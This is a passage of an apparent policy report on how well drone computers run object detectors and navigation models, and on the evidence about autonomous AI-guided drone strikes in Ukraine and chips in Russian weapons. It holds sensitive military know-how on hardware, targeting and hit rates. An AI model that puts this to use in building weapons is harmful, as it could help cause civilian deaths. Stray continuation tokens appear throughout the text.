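Accuracy can be compared only between rows that use the same pictures and the same version of the score. The LAF-YOLOv10 paper cites 20 frames a second as the usual minimum for a drone flying below 30 km/h. At that frame rate, a drone flying at 30 km/h moves about 40 centimetres between frames. The Jetsons reach 20 frames a second with small detectors, and the Orin NX also reaches it with a medium one at full power. The Raspberry Pi on its own does not. Ultralytics' figure of about 26 images a second for YOLO26n came from an Intel Xeon, a server CPU, so it is a poor guide to speed on a cheap board.

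VisDrone is a hard test, with many tiny objects in ten categories, so an mAP of 37.6 is better than it sounds. YOLO11m scored 83.0 for cars, 45.9 for trucks and 21.7 for tricycles with awnings. YOLO11n scored 94.0 on a second set of pictures, which were taken from directly above roads in Cyprus and labelled only with cars, buses and trucks. A small detector can therefore do very well when it has to detect only a few kinds of object, always from the same angle.

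The detector is also only one part of the system. In the test with motion correction, the detector ran at 75.8 frames a second by itself, but the full system ran at less than half that speed. *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026), a paper on measuring cucumbers with the same class of board, also warns that detector speed does not predict the speed of the whole system.

### Quantisation and pruning

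Quantisation means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits. Developers usually train models with 32-bit numbers. To convert a layer to 8 bits, software finds the range of the layer's values, divides it into 256 levels and rounds each value to the nearest level. If the values run from −1 to 1, the levels are about 0.008 apart. The software estimates some of these ranges by running sample pictures through the model. *NPU Hardware Evaluation v1.0* (Baltieri and Peruzzi, 2026) gives two reasons to quantise: numbers with fewer bits take up less memory, and most chips do whole-number arithmetic much more efficiently than decimal arithmetic.

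The memory saving matters most for language models. Llama 3.1 8B takes up 32 gigabytes at 32 bits per parameter but 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits in the small Jetson's 8 gigabytes of memory.

For vision models, the main benefit of lower numerical precision is speed. In *A Unified Framework for License Plate Identification and Character-Recognition* (2026), a plate reader on an Orin Nano processed 44.6 frames a second at 32 bits, 89.2 at 16 bits and 147 at 8 bits. Its memory use fell from 840 to 315 megabytes, and the 8-bit version drew 9.4 watts. *Efficient Edge Deployment of Quantized YOLOv4-Tiny for Aerial Emergency Object Detection* (2025) reported that power use on a Raspberry Pi 5 fell from 7.1 to 4.0 watts after conversion to 8 bits, though these figures come from single meter readings.

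Using 8-bit numbers isn't always worthwhile. *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026) tested fruit detectors on an Orin Nano Super. With NVIDIA's optimising software and 16-bit numbers, the time per picture fell from about 29 milliseconds to 6, energy use fell by about 65%, and accuracy hardly changed. Moving to 8 bits saved another 12–14% of the energy but almost no time, and it reduced accuracy considerably more.

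Jo and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy on COCO. Their detector scored 45.2 uncompressed and between 39.2 and 43.7 in the vendors' own pipelines, a loss of 1.5 to 6 points. *Hardware optimization on Android for inference of AI models* (2025) found an average loss of about 6.5 points for YOLOv8 detectors on phones. Image classifiers, which name what is in a picture without locating it, lost less than 3%. YOLO26n scores only 3.6 points higher than YOLOv8n, which came out about three years earlier, so a poor conversion can cancel several years of progress in detector design. Developers can recover some of the loss by briefly retraining the model after compressing it.

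Pruning removes parts of a network that contribute little to its output. Baltieri and Peruzzi note that some chips run a pruned network faster only if the removed parts follow a regular pattern. NVIDIA's "sparse" speeds apply to networks with such a pattern.

In their survey *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment*, Le, Le and Vo (2026) find that developers using boards like the Jetson mostly rely on quantisation, since small and medium models already fit. Heavier compression is more common on microcontrollers. Even an 8-bit version of MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, needs 1.7 megabytes of working memory, and a typical microcontroller has 0.32. The board tests above did not measure pruning separately, so how much accuracy pruning loses is less certain.

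### Navigation without satellite signals

A drone without satellite navigation can estimate its movement from its camera and motion sensors, but small errors add up. Comparing the camera's view with stored satellite images can correct them. *NGPS* (Sharma, 2026) tested this combination on a Jetson Orin NX aboard a six-rotor drone, in five flights totaling 47 minutes.

In the four flights at 60 to 100 metres, the typical error was between 1.8 and 2.7 metres, similar to ordinary satellite navigation. At 150 metres, it was 6.0 metres. Without the satellite pictures, the typical error over all five flights was 10.4 metres, and the worst was 31 metres. Each comparison took 0.39 seconds on the board's graphics processor and 2.1 seconds on its general-purpose processor, so this task benefits from AI hardware. Sharma did not report power use.

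The drone flew at only 7 to 14 km/h. About 13% of the comparisons failed, rising to 22% at 150 metres. After a failure, the system had to rely on its motion estimate until it found another match. It needs a height of at least about 40 metres, and it does worse over plain fields or where the ground has changed since the satellite picture was taken.

*SWA-PF* (2025) reports an error below 9 metres using only a single low-resolution satellite picture. But published averages in this field can make a system look more accurate than it is. *Hierarchical Image Matching for UAV Absolute Visual Localization* (2025), following an earlier benchmark, counts any position within 25 metres as a success and averages the error only over the parts of the flight where the system had drifted no more than 50 metres.

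Steering around nearby obstacles takes much less computing than working out a position on a map. *A 360-Degree Vision Dataset for Learning Yaw Control on GPS-Denied Micro-UAVs* (2026) describes a small network that turns a tiny drone left or right, and a Jetson Orin ran it more than 650 times a second. That figure covers only the network, not the camera or flight controls.

### Small vision-language models

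A vision-language model takes pictures and text and answers in text. It can follow an instruction such as "find the yellow cabinet" without special training on cabinets, but it needs far more computing than a detector.

In *Seeing at the Edge*, Liao, Kondle and colleagues (2026) ran a model with about 2 billion parameters on a Jetson Orin Nano Super and on a Raspberry Pi 5, with and without a Hailo-10H add-on. They ran each of 30 prompts with pictures three times and measured the power drawn by the whole computer. They could mark 25 of the answers as right or wrong.

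| Hardware | Tokens a second | Seconds per answer | Watts | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano Super | 24.9 | 5.6 | 13.5 | 64% |
| Raspberry Pi 5 with Hailo-10H | 16.3 | 9.7 | 6.6 | 60% |
| Raspberry Pi 5 alone | 5.9 | 22.8 | 9.2 | 60% |

The difference in accuracy amounts to a single question. The questions involved counting cars, reading signs and checking sums on a receipt, and a model that gets more than a third of them wrong is not dependable. Shrinking the pictures to save energy lowered accuracy, which fell from 60% to 48% on the Jetson when the longer side went from 1,120 pixels to 448.

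Researchers have also flown drones with such models on board. *VLA-AN* (2025) describes a drone that followed multi-step instructions in everyday language, such as turning, approaching a cabinet and finding a clock symbol, with all computing done on an Orin NX. Better software made its models 7 to 9 times faster. In *A Hierarchical Onboard Vision-Language-Navigation Framework for Aerial Robots in Complex Environments* (2026), the same board produced a token every 0.032 seconds with a 2-billion-parameter model and every 0.062 seconds with a compressed 4-billion-parameter one. A 20-token answer from the smaller model would take about 0.6 seconds, which is fast enough for choosing the drone's next direction but much too slow for correcting its course on every camera frame.

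Larger systems are slower still. The system in *Memory-Augmented Multimodal Large Language Models for Small Object Understanding* (2026), which follows objects that a user describes in words, ran at 5.8 frames a second on the AGX Orin after extensive optimisation. According to the paper, the system is not meant for fast control. Even a partly optimised version needed about 9 gigabytes of memory, more than the Orin Nano has.

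### Boards from other makers

Jo and colleagues ran the same detector on four NPUs from three companies in Israel and South Korea, so their results are directly relevant to whether denying one product would matter. The slowest NPU processed only 10 frames a second, but it was running a medium-sized model, and a smaller one would be faster. Rated speed was a poor guide to actual speed. The Hailo-8 and the DX-M1 are rated at 26 and 25 TOPS, but one took 28 milliseconds per picture and the other took 54.

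One weakness of this test is that three of the NPUs were plugged into an NVIDIA Jetson, which loaded the pictures and passed them on. Liao and colleagues' test partly makes up for this, because their Raspberry Pi ran a harder task without NVIDIA hardware, at two-thirds of the Jetson's speed and half its power.

Chinese boards are another alternative. *Real-Time Foreign Object Recognition Based on Improved Wavelet Scattering Deep Network* (2025) compared three Chinese Orange Pi boards with a Raspberry Pi 4B and the original Jetson Nano. All five ran the paper's recognition model on high-definition images at more than 30 frames a second, and the fastest, an Orange Pi 5B, reached 149. The researchers designed the model themselves to be lightweight, so the result doesn't show that the boards would do as well with a standard detector.

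Price is not a serious barrier either. *Cloud to Edge* (2026) lists the Orin Nano Super kit at $305 and the Raspberry Pi 5 with a Hailo-10H at $452. A $100 module from the Chinese company M5Stack is rated at 3.2 TOPS, in theory nearly 20 times the computing power YOLO26n needs to process 30 frames a second.

Most of these alternatives are also far below the US export limit of 4,800 TPP. The speeds in Baltieri and Peruzzi's survey give the Hailo-8 a TPP of 208, and it typically draws 2.5 watts, not counting its host computer. The Metis, from the Dutch company Axelera, has a TPP of about 1,700. Axelera's next chip, the Europa, would exceed the limit at about 5,000, but it draws up to 45 watts.

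Switching boards takes work. Four of Baltieri and Peruzzi's twelve test models failed on the Hailo-8 because the chip doesn't support every operation a network might use. Le and colleagues found no common format that works equally well on Jetson, Hailo and Google's Coral hardware, so a developer has to convert and check the model again for each one. NVIDIA's boards accept the widest range of models, which helps anyone trying new designs. But a manufacturer only has to switch once per design, and popular detectors already run on most of these chips. Denying a manufacturer the Jetson would probably add some engineering time and perhaps reduce accuracy by a few points.

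### Constraints that have eased since 2023

In August 2023, Miller and Lohn (2023) examined whether the best AI models of late 2022 could run on drones, satellites and cars in *Onboard AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They concluded that small drones could not carry the hardware for the best detectors. The largest YOLOv7 model scored about 57 on COCO but needed a high-power graphics card, while the smallest could run on a low-power chip and scored 38.7. They also noted that the computers in captured Russian Orlan-10 drones were too weak for most AI models.

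Limits on memory and processing speed have eased the most. Miller and Lohn wrote that even Meta's smallest LLaMA language model, with 7 billion parameters, used up the capacity of many data-centre chips. A slightly larger successor now runs on the small Jetson when it uses 4-bit numbers. Medium-sized detectors now run at video speed on a board that fits in a drone, so designers no longer have to settle for the smallest detectors.

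Small detectors themselves have improved less. YOLO26n scores only about two points more than the smallest YOLOv7, and large models are still clearly better.

Power is now a manageable constraint for detection. A board drawing 10 watts for a 20-minute flight uses 3.3 watt-hours, about a quarter of a phone battery. Heat depends on the hardware. In Liao and colleagues' 30-minute tests, the Raspberry Pi without an accelerator reached about 85°C and slowed itself down after 14 to 17 minutes, losing 24% of its speed. With the Hailo accelerator, it stayed at about 55°C and kept its speed. The Jetson stayed at or below 65°C. But these computers had fans and sat in a 20°C room, and a sealed case in summer would be harder to cool.

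Miller and Lohn also concluded that a country that can't obtain the most powerful data-centre chips may still be able to compete on the battlefield, where weapons use much smaller ones. The later tests support this conclusion.

### Jamming, smoke and camouflage

Accuracy often drops when a model meets scenes unlike its training data. Miller and Lohn cite an experiment in which object recognition models did 40–45% worse on pictures chosen to resemble the real world than on other benchmarks. The traffic-monitoring review says that existing drone datasets contain very little rain, fog, snow or darkness and that many cover only a few places. A detector trained on Chinese city streets may do much worse over a muddy field in winter.

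These datasets include few of the problems found on battlefields. VisDrone and COCO mostly show ordinary streets and everyday objects that nobody is trying to hide, so scores on them are little evidence of how well a system would detect vehicles under nets, behind smoke or next to decoys. Motion blur alone caused some failures in the indoor-style navigation tests with vision-language models. The tests also lacked jamming. Sharma's system ignored satellite signals, but a satellite receiver on the drone worked throughout to record its true position.

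The mAP score also doesn't give the error rate of a detector in use. Jo and colleagues calculated the score from every detection in which the model had at least 0.1% confidence, whereas their speed tests used a more realistic cut-off of 25%. The score also treats all mistakes within a category alike, although mistaking an ambulance for an army truck is much worse than missing the truck.

Some of these differences cause benchmarks to understate performance in the field. A benchmark usually scores each picture separately, but a drone flying towards a vehicle sees it in hundreds of frames, and the vehicle looks larger as the drone gets closer. A modest detection score also matters less when the onboard processor guides the drone on the last leg of its flight than when it selects the target.

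How reliable a detector must be depends on who is using the weapon. Miller and Lohn judged the open detectors of 2022 too unreliable for automatic targeting, but warned that some adversaries would accept lower performance. An army that can afford to lose several cheap drones for each hit, and cares little about hitting the wrong target, could use a detector that a more careful army would reject.

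## What drones in Ukraine have done without an operator

Russia and Ukraine both use small onboard processors in combat, mostly to steer a drone over the last stretch of an attack. Soldiers and manufacturers have described this guidance in many interviews. Onboard target selection is much rarer, and the public knows about it mainly from wreckage and from statements by a few officials and businesspeople.

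### Last-leg guidance on Ukrainian drones

Most of Ukraine's small attack drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using live video from the drone's camera. Front-line operators put the success rate of cheap FPV missions at 10–15%, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Even very skilled pilots reach only 30–50%. Jammers near the target cut the radio link, hills and buildings block it, and the video can arrive two or three seconds late, so a moving truck is no longer where the pilot sees it.

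Last-leg guidance avoids most of these problems. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a last-leg guidance module, with a camera and a small computer, for about $50 to $100. The cheapest current Jetson kit costs $399. The module is one of the best-known guidance products of the war, and its hardware is much cheaper, and probably slower, than the boards in most of the bench tests. An export limit low enough to cover the Orin Nano might still not cover this module.

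The number in use has grown quickly, but nobody has published a good recent count. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year. The news agency RBC-Ukraine reported that by late 2025 the defence ministry had certified The Fourth Law's module and about 20 brigades were using it. According to the website Trench Art, large-scale use of AI targeting began in 2025 on FPV drones and in 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones. In July 2026 the drone news site DroneXL (2026) wrote that last-leg targeting was already standard across Ukraine's FPV fleet in October 2025.

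That is probably too strong, because twenty brigades are only part of the army, although other companies sell similar systems. Some simpler drones are controlled through fibre-optic cables, which are immune to jamming and need no sophisticated software. The Center for European Policy Analysis has reported that these drones still dominated the battlefield while commanders waited for AI systems to improve.

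### How much guidance improves hit rates

In the CSIS interviews, the source of the most widely quoted figures, people from several military organisations and companies agreed that guidance raises the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. A unit then needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) cites preliminary data from one brigade, whose hit rate rose from 20% to 80%. The article attributes the increase to software that can follow a target through shadows and tree cover, where simpler trackers lose it.

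The Fourth Law claims that its module produces two to four times as many hits and adds 10–20% to the cost of each drone. DroneXL calculates that this would cut the cost of each successful strike by roughly 40–70%, but notes that the figures are the manufacturer's own. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* reports ten hits in ten launches in early tests of the module. A system with a true hit rate of 74% would do that in about one of every twenty sets of ten launches, so the result is compatible with the other figures and doesn't establish a higher hit rate.

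All of these numbers come from people who make, sell or use the product, and none comes from a controlled comparison. The units that receive new modules first may have better pilots, or may save the modules for easy targets. The size of the gain also depends on the pilot's skill. A novice who goes from hitting 10% of the time to 75% improves more than sevenfold, while an expert who already hits half the time can at most double that rate. A hit also doesn't always destroy the target. CSIS reports that current systems strike within a "reasonable radius", so a tank will probably be hit, but not necessarily at its weakest point.

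Even if most of these doubts are justified, there is still a good case for buying the module. If it adds 20% to the cost of a drone, it pays for itself once the hit rate rises by 20%, from 15% of missions to 18%. Armies would therefore still want it even if the real improvement were a small fraction of the advertised one. It is also appealing because soldiers can learn the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day, according to CSIS.

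The software makes errors that a person would not. CEPA reports that it has trouble with trees and sometimes mistakes the glint on a puddle for a vehicle, so operators have to double-check its automatic locks. According to CSIS, the decision to attack remained "squarely in the human domain" in Ukraine in early 2025.

Companies were already planning drones that select their own targets. CSIS describes a module called ZIR, about the size of a bar of soap, that detects infantry, trucks, tanks and civilian cars from about a kilometre away. Its maker wants the drone to fly, find a target and attack it independently. The Fourth Law has a five-stage plan that would reduce the pilot's job to launching the drone and marking a point on a map. Both companies are starting with last-leg guidance and plan to add target selection later. They expect to sell both functions for use on inexpensive computers.

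### Last-leg guidance on Russian drones

Russia's best example is the Molniya, a fixed-wing attack drone of foam and plywood that civilian volunteers first built in garages. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), a second CSIS study, traces its history. The drone was first reported in combat in May 2024, and the Russian government then paid to expand production. The first model reportedly cost about $300, and a reconnaissance version with better optics and a satellite link costs about $5,000. The Lancet, an older Russian attack drone with similar abilities, costs around $50,000. In September 2025, Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets.

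Bondar reports that every mass-produced Molniya now has basic guidance for the last leg of its flight. The software follows a moving patch that stands out from the background without identifying the object, which takes far less computation than recognising a tank.

Such claims are not always backed by evidence. ZALA Aero, which makes the Lancet drone, released footage of one hitting a Ukrainian naval drone, and reports credited AI with the final approach. Ukrainian specialists who watched the footage told CSIS that the flight path looked like a human pilot's. A Lancet operator has separately described an AI feature that takes over at the end of an attack, so the drone may well have such guidance, but the footage doesn't demonstrate it. Another Russian company, Kronshtadt, has promoted coordinated drone swarms since 2021, but Bondar found no evidence that it ever fielded one.

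### The Shahed MS001

The Shahed is an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone. The ordinary version flies to coordinates that its crew enters before launch, so it needs no pilot or AI. It cannot follow a moving target or correct its aim visually.

Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* reports that on 19 June 2025 Ukraine confirmed the first combat use of a Shahed with a camera, an AI module and a radio control system. That month, Ukrainian Major General Vladyslav Klochkov said a downed variant, the MS001, could see, analyse, decide and strike without outside commands. He listed a Jetson Orin, a thermal camera and a radio modem among its parts.

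The modem makes this a weak case for onboard target selection. A drone with a camera and a radio link can send its pictures to a person who picks the target. The Jetson might be recognising objects for that person, compressing the video or helping with navigation. Klochkov's description could be right, but the same parts would suit a Shahed that a remote pilot steers for the last few minutes.

### The V2U

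In mid-2025 most specialists doubted that either army had drones that chose their own targets. Stepanenko (2025) surveyed both sides' programmes for the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, and titled the report *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Bondar, who wrote both CSIS studies, had concluded in the first that autonomy in the full military sense was absent from the battlefield, but by April 2026 judged that Russia had "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat".

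The V2U is a small Russian attack drone that carries up to 3 kilograms of explosives over 40 to 60 kilometres, or more than 100 with a petrol engine. According to Ukrainian intelligence and technical examinations, it contains a Jetson Orin on a Chinese circuit board, along with Chinese motors and batteries. Its software reportedly includes a trained copy of YOLOv5, an older object detector from Ultralytics.

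The main evidence that V2U drones can work without an operator is that those Ukraine intercepted in October and November 2025 had no modem or other means of communication. Those intercepted in June and July had modems for the mobile phone network, which could have connected them to an operator. Bondar also cites the drones' behaviour. They flew where jamming should have stopped them, seemed to pick targets independently and moved in groups of six or seven with distinctive markings on their wings. Bondar suggests that the drones may recognise one another by these markings, but says this is an inference.

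The V2U's missing modem is good evidence that nobody was steering it, because the drone had no way to receive commands. But an ordinary Shahed also flies without a pilot, so the missing modem doesn't show that the V2U's software chose what to hit. The detector is better evidence of that, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates has little use for one.

Accounts differ on what the V2U does with its detector. Bondar writes that it recognises vehicles, infrastructure and people by shape, contrast and motion, not by category. That is odd for YOLOv5, which labels every object it finds with a category. In November 2025 RBC-Ukraine cited Ukrainian experts who credited the drone only with "partial autonomous navigation", while Frontliner describes a V2U from October as identifying and selecting targets on its own. Given these conflicting accounts, Bondar's "likely" seems about right.

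If the report of YOLOv5 is correct, it puts a rough number on the compute behind a weapon of this kind. Ultralytics lists 205.7 billion operations per image for the largest standard version. Training it for 300 passes over COCO takes:

(205.7 × 10^9) × 3 × 118,000 × 300 ≈ 2.2 × 10^19 FLOP

This is about 460,000 times below the EU threshold, and a small drone would more likely carry one of the lighter versions.

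### The strikes on Zaporizhzhia

Ukrainian officials say that in May 2026 Russia began testing autonomous drones against Zaporizhzhia, a large city in south-eastern Ukraine close to the front. The drones were Molniyas, but no pilot marked their targets. They arrived in waves and attacked military recruitment centres and petrol stations, where they aimed at pumps and propane tanks. The officials do not know why Russia chose these targets.

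On 6 July about six drones flew at the city. One headed for a petrol station, failed to get round a nearby building, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old university student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

The public learned of the drone's guidance seven weeks later from *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a *New York Times* report based on interviews with drone experts, military commanders and the forensic team that had examined the wreckage. In their account, people had programmed the drone to fly to that station. Once it was close, its software chose the exact target, most likely the propane tanks, because developers had trained it to recognise such tanks. Bondar told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system causing civilian deaths. Bondar's April study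 had already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U, but "casualties" also covers the wounded.

Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) lists the reasons Ukrainian investigators gave for ruling out a pilot. Some of these reasons are much stronger than others.

| Evidence | What follows from it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The drones had cameras but no antennas | Nobody could fly them by radio | Drones with preset coordinates can also fly without an antenna |
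| None of the group of about six was transmitting on 6 July | No pilot was receiving live video by radio during the attack | How the drones chose where to strike |
| The drones carried Jetson Orin computers | They had enough computing power to recognise objects in live video | The same computer can handle navigation or last-leg guidance |
| The computer's memory held images of the terrain | The drone could follow landmarks without satellite signals | Finding the way to a place is not choosing a target there |
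| Readable code listed types of target, such as propane tanks | The software was looking for a kind of object and not just flying to a point | Only Ukrainian officials have described the code |

The code is the most important evidence, but it isn't sufficient without the first two items. A drone that highlights possible targets for a pilot to approve could also carry a list of target types. With no antenna and no transmission, there was no radio link through which a pilot could have given approval. A drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable doesn't need an antenna either, but it carries a spool and trails the cable behind it, which a forensic team would be very unlikely to miss.

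The stored images have a close civilian parallel in Sharma's navigation tests, in which an Orin NX compared the camera's view with satellite pictures. On their own, they would suggest a drone that can find a petrol station under heavy jamming and then dive at a fixed spot. The processor is even weaker evidence. Bondar called it "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, which is fair if it is taken as a sign of intent. But a Jetson in the wreckage shows only what a weapon's designers could have done. Ukrainian intelligence has also found a Jetson Orin in the S-71M cruise missile, and the reconnaissance Molniya carries a more powerful computer too.

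### How far outsiders have checked the evidence

Nearly all of this information comes from Ukraine, which wants its allies to stop Western electronics from reaching Russia. Reports of American chips in Russian autonomous weapons help its case. The reports may still be true, but Ukraine's motive is a reason to separate what outsiders have confirmed from what Ukrainian officials have told them.

Fairly little of this account is confirmed. Officials showed the *Times* reporters debris from two of the drones, which had failed to explode, and the reporters photographed the computers inside. Nvidia agreed that the photographs showed Jetson Orins. The claims about the radio silence, the terrain images and the code come only from Ukrainian officials and investigators. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

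This last gap matters because the evidence comes from several drones. The observation of radio silence covers the fatal drone, which was in the group on 6 July, and investigators say they examined its remains. The photographs show other drones. Russia was probably sending the same model in each wave, and if so, what investigators learned from an intact drone also applies to the one that exploded. Ukraine had already found wreckage with a camera, a computer and no antenna before 6 July, so the design was not new that day.

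An outside laboratory could settle most of the remaining doubt by recovering the software from one intact computer and running it on test footage to see whether it picks out propane tanks it has not encountered before. Ukraine may prefer to keep the software secret while working out how to fool it. Until someone runs such a test, the most reasonable reading is that the drones did select their final targets, mainly because five separate clues fit that explanation and no rival explanation fits the code.

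Nobody has published the number of launches or hits, so the system's hit rate is unknown and can't be compared with the 70–80% for last-leg guidance. Kramer writes that self-targeting drones can hunt with greater precision than a human pilot, but the only Zaporizhzhia drone whose flight the reports describe in any detail hit the wrong target, and several others failed to detonate.

### What people decided before launch

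*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) calls the drone "fully autonomous", which is accurate for the flight but misleading about the attack as a whole. People chose the city and the petrol station, loaded pictures of the route, and decided which kinds of object the software should look for. They trained it to find those objects, in virtual reality according to Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute. Then they launched the drone, knowing that they could not call it back.

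The software only had to recognise an object of the right kind at the station and steer into it. That counts as onboard target selection, but the choice was narrow. A crew that sends an ordinary Shahed to a petrol station's coordinates has made nearly the same decision, and the result for people nearby may be no different.

The software also did not pick out the three people who died. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone never reached its target because it could not manoeuvre around the building. The deaths followed from a flying error on the way to a target that people had chosen in the middle of a city, so better target recognition would not have prevented them. A pilot with a live picture might have steered clear of the wall, or seen the people and attacked anyway.

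If a crew gave the same drone a wider search area, such as 50 kilometres of road, and told it to look for trucks, the software would decide which truck to destroy and therefore who died. The V2U may already work more like this, since it reportedly searches for targets independently.

### Ukraine's own tests

Ukraine has tested such weapons too. In an interview, Mykhailo Fedorov, whom President Volodymyr Zelensky had just dismissed as defence minister, described a drone that chooses its targets with no radio link to a pilot (Kramer, 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). Ukraine had used it in test strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea but had not begun mass production. Meduza reports no known deaths from these attacks.

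Fedorov had run the ministry for six months and was in a position to know. His statement also goes beyond Ukraine's official line that it fields no systems that select and attack targets without human involvement, and officials rarely invent things that embarrass their own government. But Fedorov is also the country's leading advocate of robot warfare, and he named this weapon as one that might be worth joining a private company to work on. The interview is good evidence that the tests took place, but it doesn't show how they went because it gives no number of flights, hits or mistakes.

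At a Ukrainian embassy press event in 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who makes drones, told *New Scientist* that Ukraine had sent ten autonomous quadcopters to the front in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes him on the result: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." If his account is true, software was choosing human targets in Ukraine two years before the deaths in Zaporizhzhia. Even that would not be an undisputed first, because a UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones able to attack without a data link to an operator.

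The claim is unusual because the drones reportedly had full authority to select and kill, whereas flying without a live link has become fairly common in Ukraine (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The journal traces the claim to Kokhanovskyy, who supplies drone technology and has a commercial reason to impress an audience. Kyiv has not confirmed the trial and, according to the journal, probably never will. Its silence is weak evidence either way, because admitting to a real trial would be awkward for the government. The claim should be taken seriously but not counted as an established case, since it rests on the word of one person with an interest in it, given two years later.

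Kokhanovskyy's description also suggests that the software's task is easy. A drone that is allowed to attack anyone in a stretch of front line only has to find people, which very small detectors have done for years. It doesn't have to tell a soldier from a medic, or a man with a rifle from one with his hands up.

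## What parts recovered from weapons show about export controls

Ukrainian investigators who search wreckage for clues about a drone's guidance also find dozens of chips printed with their makers' names, and sometimes with a date. These markings are the most direct evidence of whether export controls keep ordinary electronics out of Russian weapons. Nearly all of the parts fall far below any performance limit, so they are evidence about destination-based controls. Compute thresholds can't be assessed this way, because a circuit board holds no record of how much computation was used to train its software.

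### How a teardown works

Investigators photograph the weapon, open its electronic units and copy the markings from every chip they can read. A chip usually carries a logo and a part number, which they can use to find a data sheet explaining what the chip does. Some chips also carry a date code, commonly two digits for the year followed by two for the week, so 2607 means the seventh week of 2026.

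Investigators next trace the part by asking its maker when it was produced and who bought it. Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organisation that documents weapons in war zones, sent more than 1,500 trace requests between February 2022 and April 2025. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025), its joint report with an export-control specialist, describes a trace of two parts from North Korean missiles that Russia fired at Ukraine. A European company made one part in November 2017 and the other in March 2021, and legally shipped each to a Hong Kong distributor a month later. The listed customers were wholesalers in China, and the trace went no further.

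Many parts are harder to trace because they have no serial number. Another European manufacturer, whose relay was found in a North Korean missile, told CAR that it mass-produces such parts without serial numbers, sells them through many distributors and cannot track later sales. Ukraine now collects serial numbers from parts that have them. By July 2026 it had passed hundreds of these numbers to partner governments, according to the President of Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Provided Partner Countries with Hundreds of Serial Numbers* (2026).

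In these studies, an "American" part is one with an American company's brand on it. Many chip companies design their chips but pay factories in other countries to make them, so the brand often doesn't show where a chip was made.

### The main collections

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, published the first large study of recovered parts in August 2022. RUSI's *Russian weapons used against Ukraine contain western electronics* (2022) reports at least 450 types of foreign component in 27 Russian weapons and military systems. American companies apparently made 317 of them, according to Euromaidan Press' *Some 450 foreign-made microelectronic components identified in Russian weapons recovered in Ukraine* (2022). Analog Devices and Texas Instruments accounted for nearly a quarter of the Western parts (HeraldLIVE, 2022). Russia lost this equipment in the first months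 of the invasion and must have built most of it before the new export bans, so the study shows Russia's earlier dependence on foreign chips rather than the effect of the bans.

CAR's collection is larger and covers more of the war. Its teams have recorded well over 12,000 components from hundreds of Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons. In a sample of 3,211 parts from Russian weapons, foreign companies made 53% of the missile parts and 68% of the drone parts. Russian companies made 36% and 7%, and CAR could not identify the rest. Shahed drones depend on imports even more. CAR identified the brands of more than 1,400 parts from 20 Shaheds, and all but 15 were foreign to both Russia and Iran.

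CAR's teams see only some of the recovered weapons, and the condition of those weapons varies widely. A drone that crashes without exploding can yield hundreds of readable chips, while one that hits its target may yield almost none. The sample therefore probably overrepresents weapons that failed or that air defences brought down.

The third collection is War & Sanctions, a public database that Ukraine's anti-corruption agency opened in December 2023 and the country's defence intelligence agency now runs. *Most of 2,500 foreign components Ukraine found in Russian weapons* (Fornusek, 2023) reported that its early entries came from 26 countries and that American producers accounted for nearly three-quarters of them. War & Sanctions' *Components in the aggressor`s weapon* (2025) listed 4,876 components from 170 weapons in June 2025. TechRadar's *Ukraine uncovers thousands of Western-made parts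 hidden inside Russian missiles and drones* gave a total of 5,816 from 202 weapons by early August 2026. *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* (Jackson, 2026) reported 6,377 records and 214 weapon entries by 13 November.

The total rises whenever examiners open a new type of weapon or look more closely at an old one, so its growth doesn't mean that Russia is importing more parts. A record also does not show how many copies of the part Russia has. Other Ukrainian bodies count differently. YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026) reports that Ukrainian prosecutors have catalogued more than 16,000 foreign components.

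Official totals for whole attacks need even more care. In July 2026 Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, said that the missiles and drones Russia had fired at Kyiv and its region in six months contained 35,000 foreign components. The weapons he listed add up to about 6,400, which would mean an average of fewer than six foreign components in each. But one Geran-3, a Russian jet-powered drone based on an Iranian design, contained 45, according to DroneXL (2026). The true total must be far higher unless most of the drones were very simple decoys.

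### What date codes can establish

A date code can rule out that a chip came from a stockpile Russia built up before the 2022 invasion, but cannot confirm it. A chip stamped in 2025 was made too late, while one stamped in 2019 may have reached Russia at any time since, because distributors can keep old stock for years.

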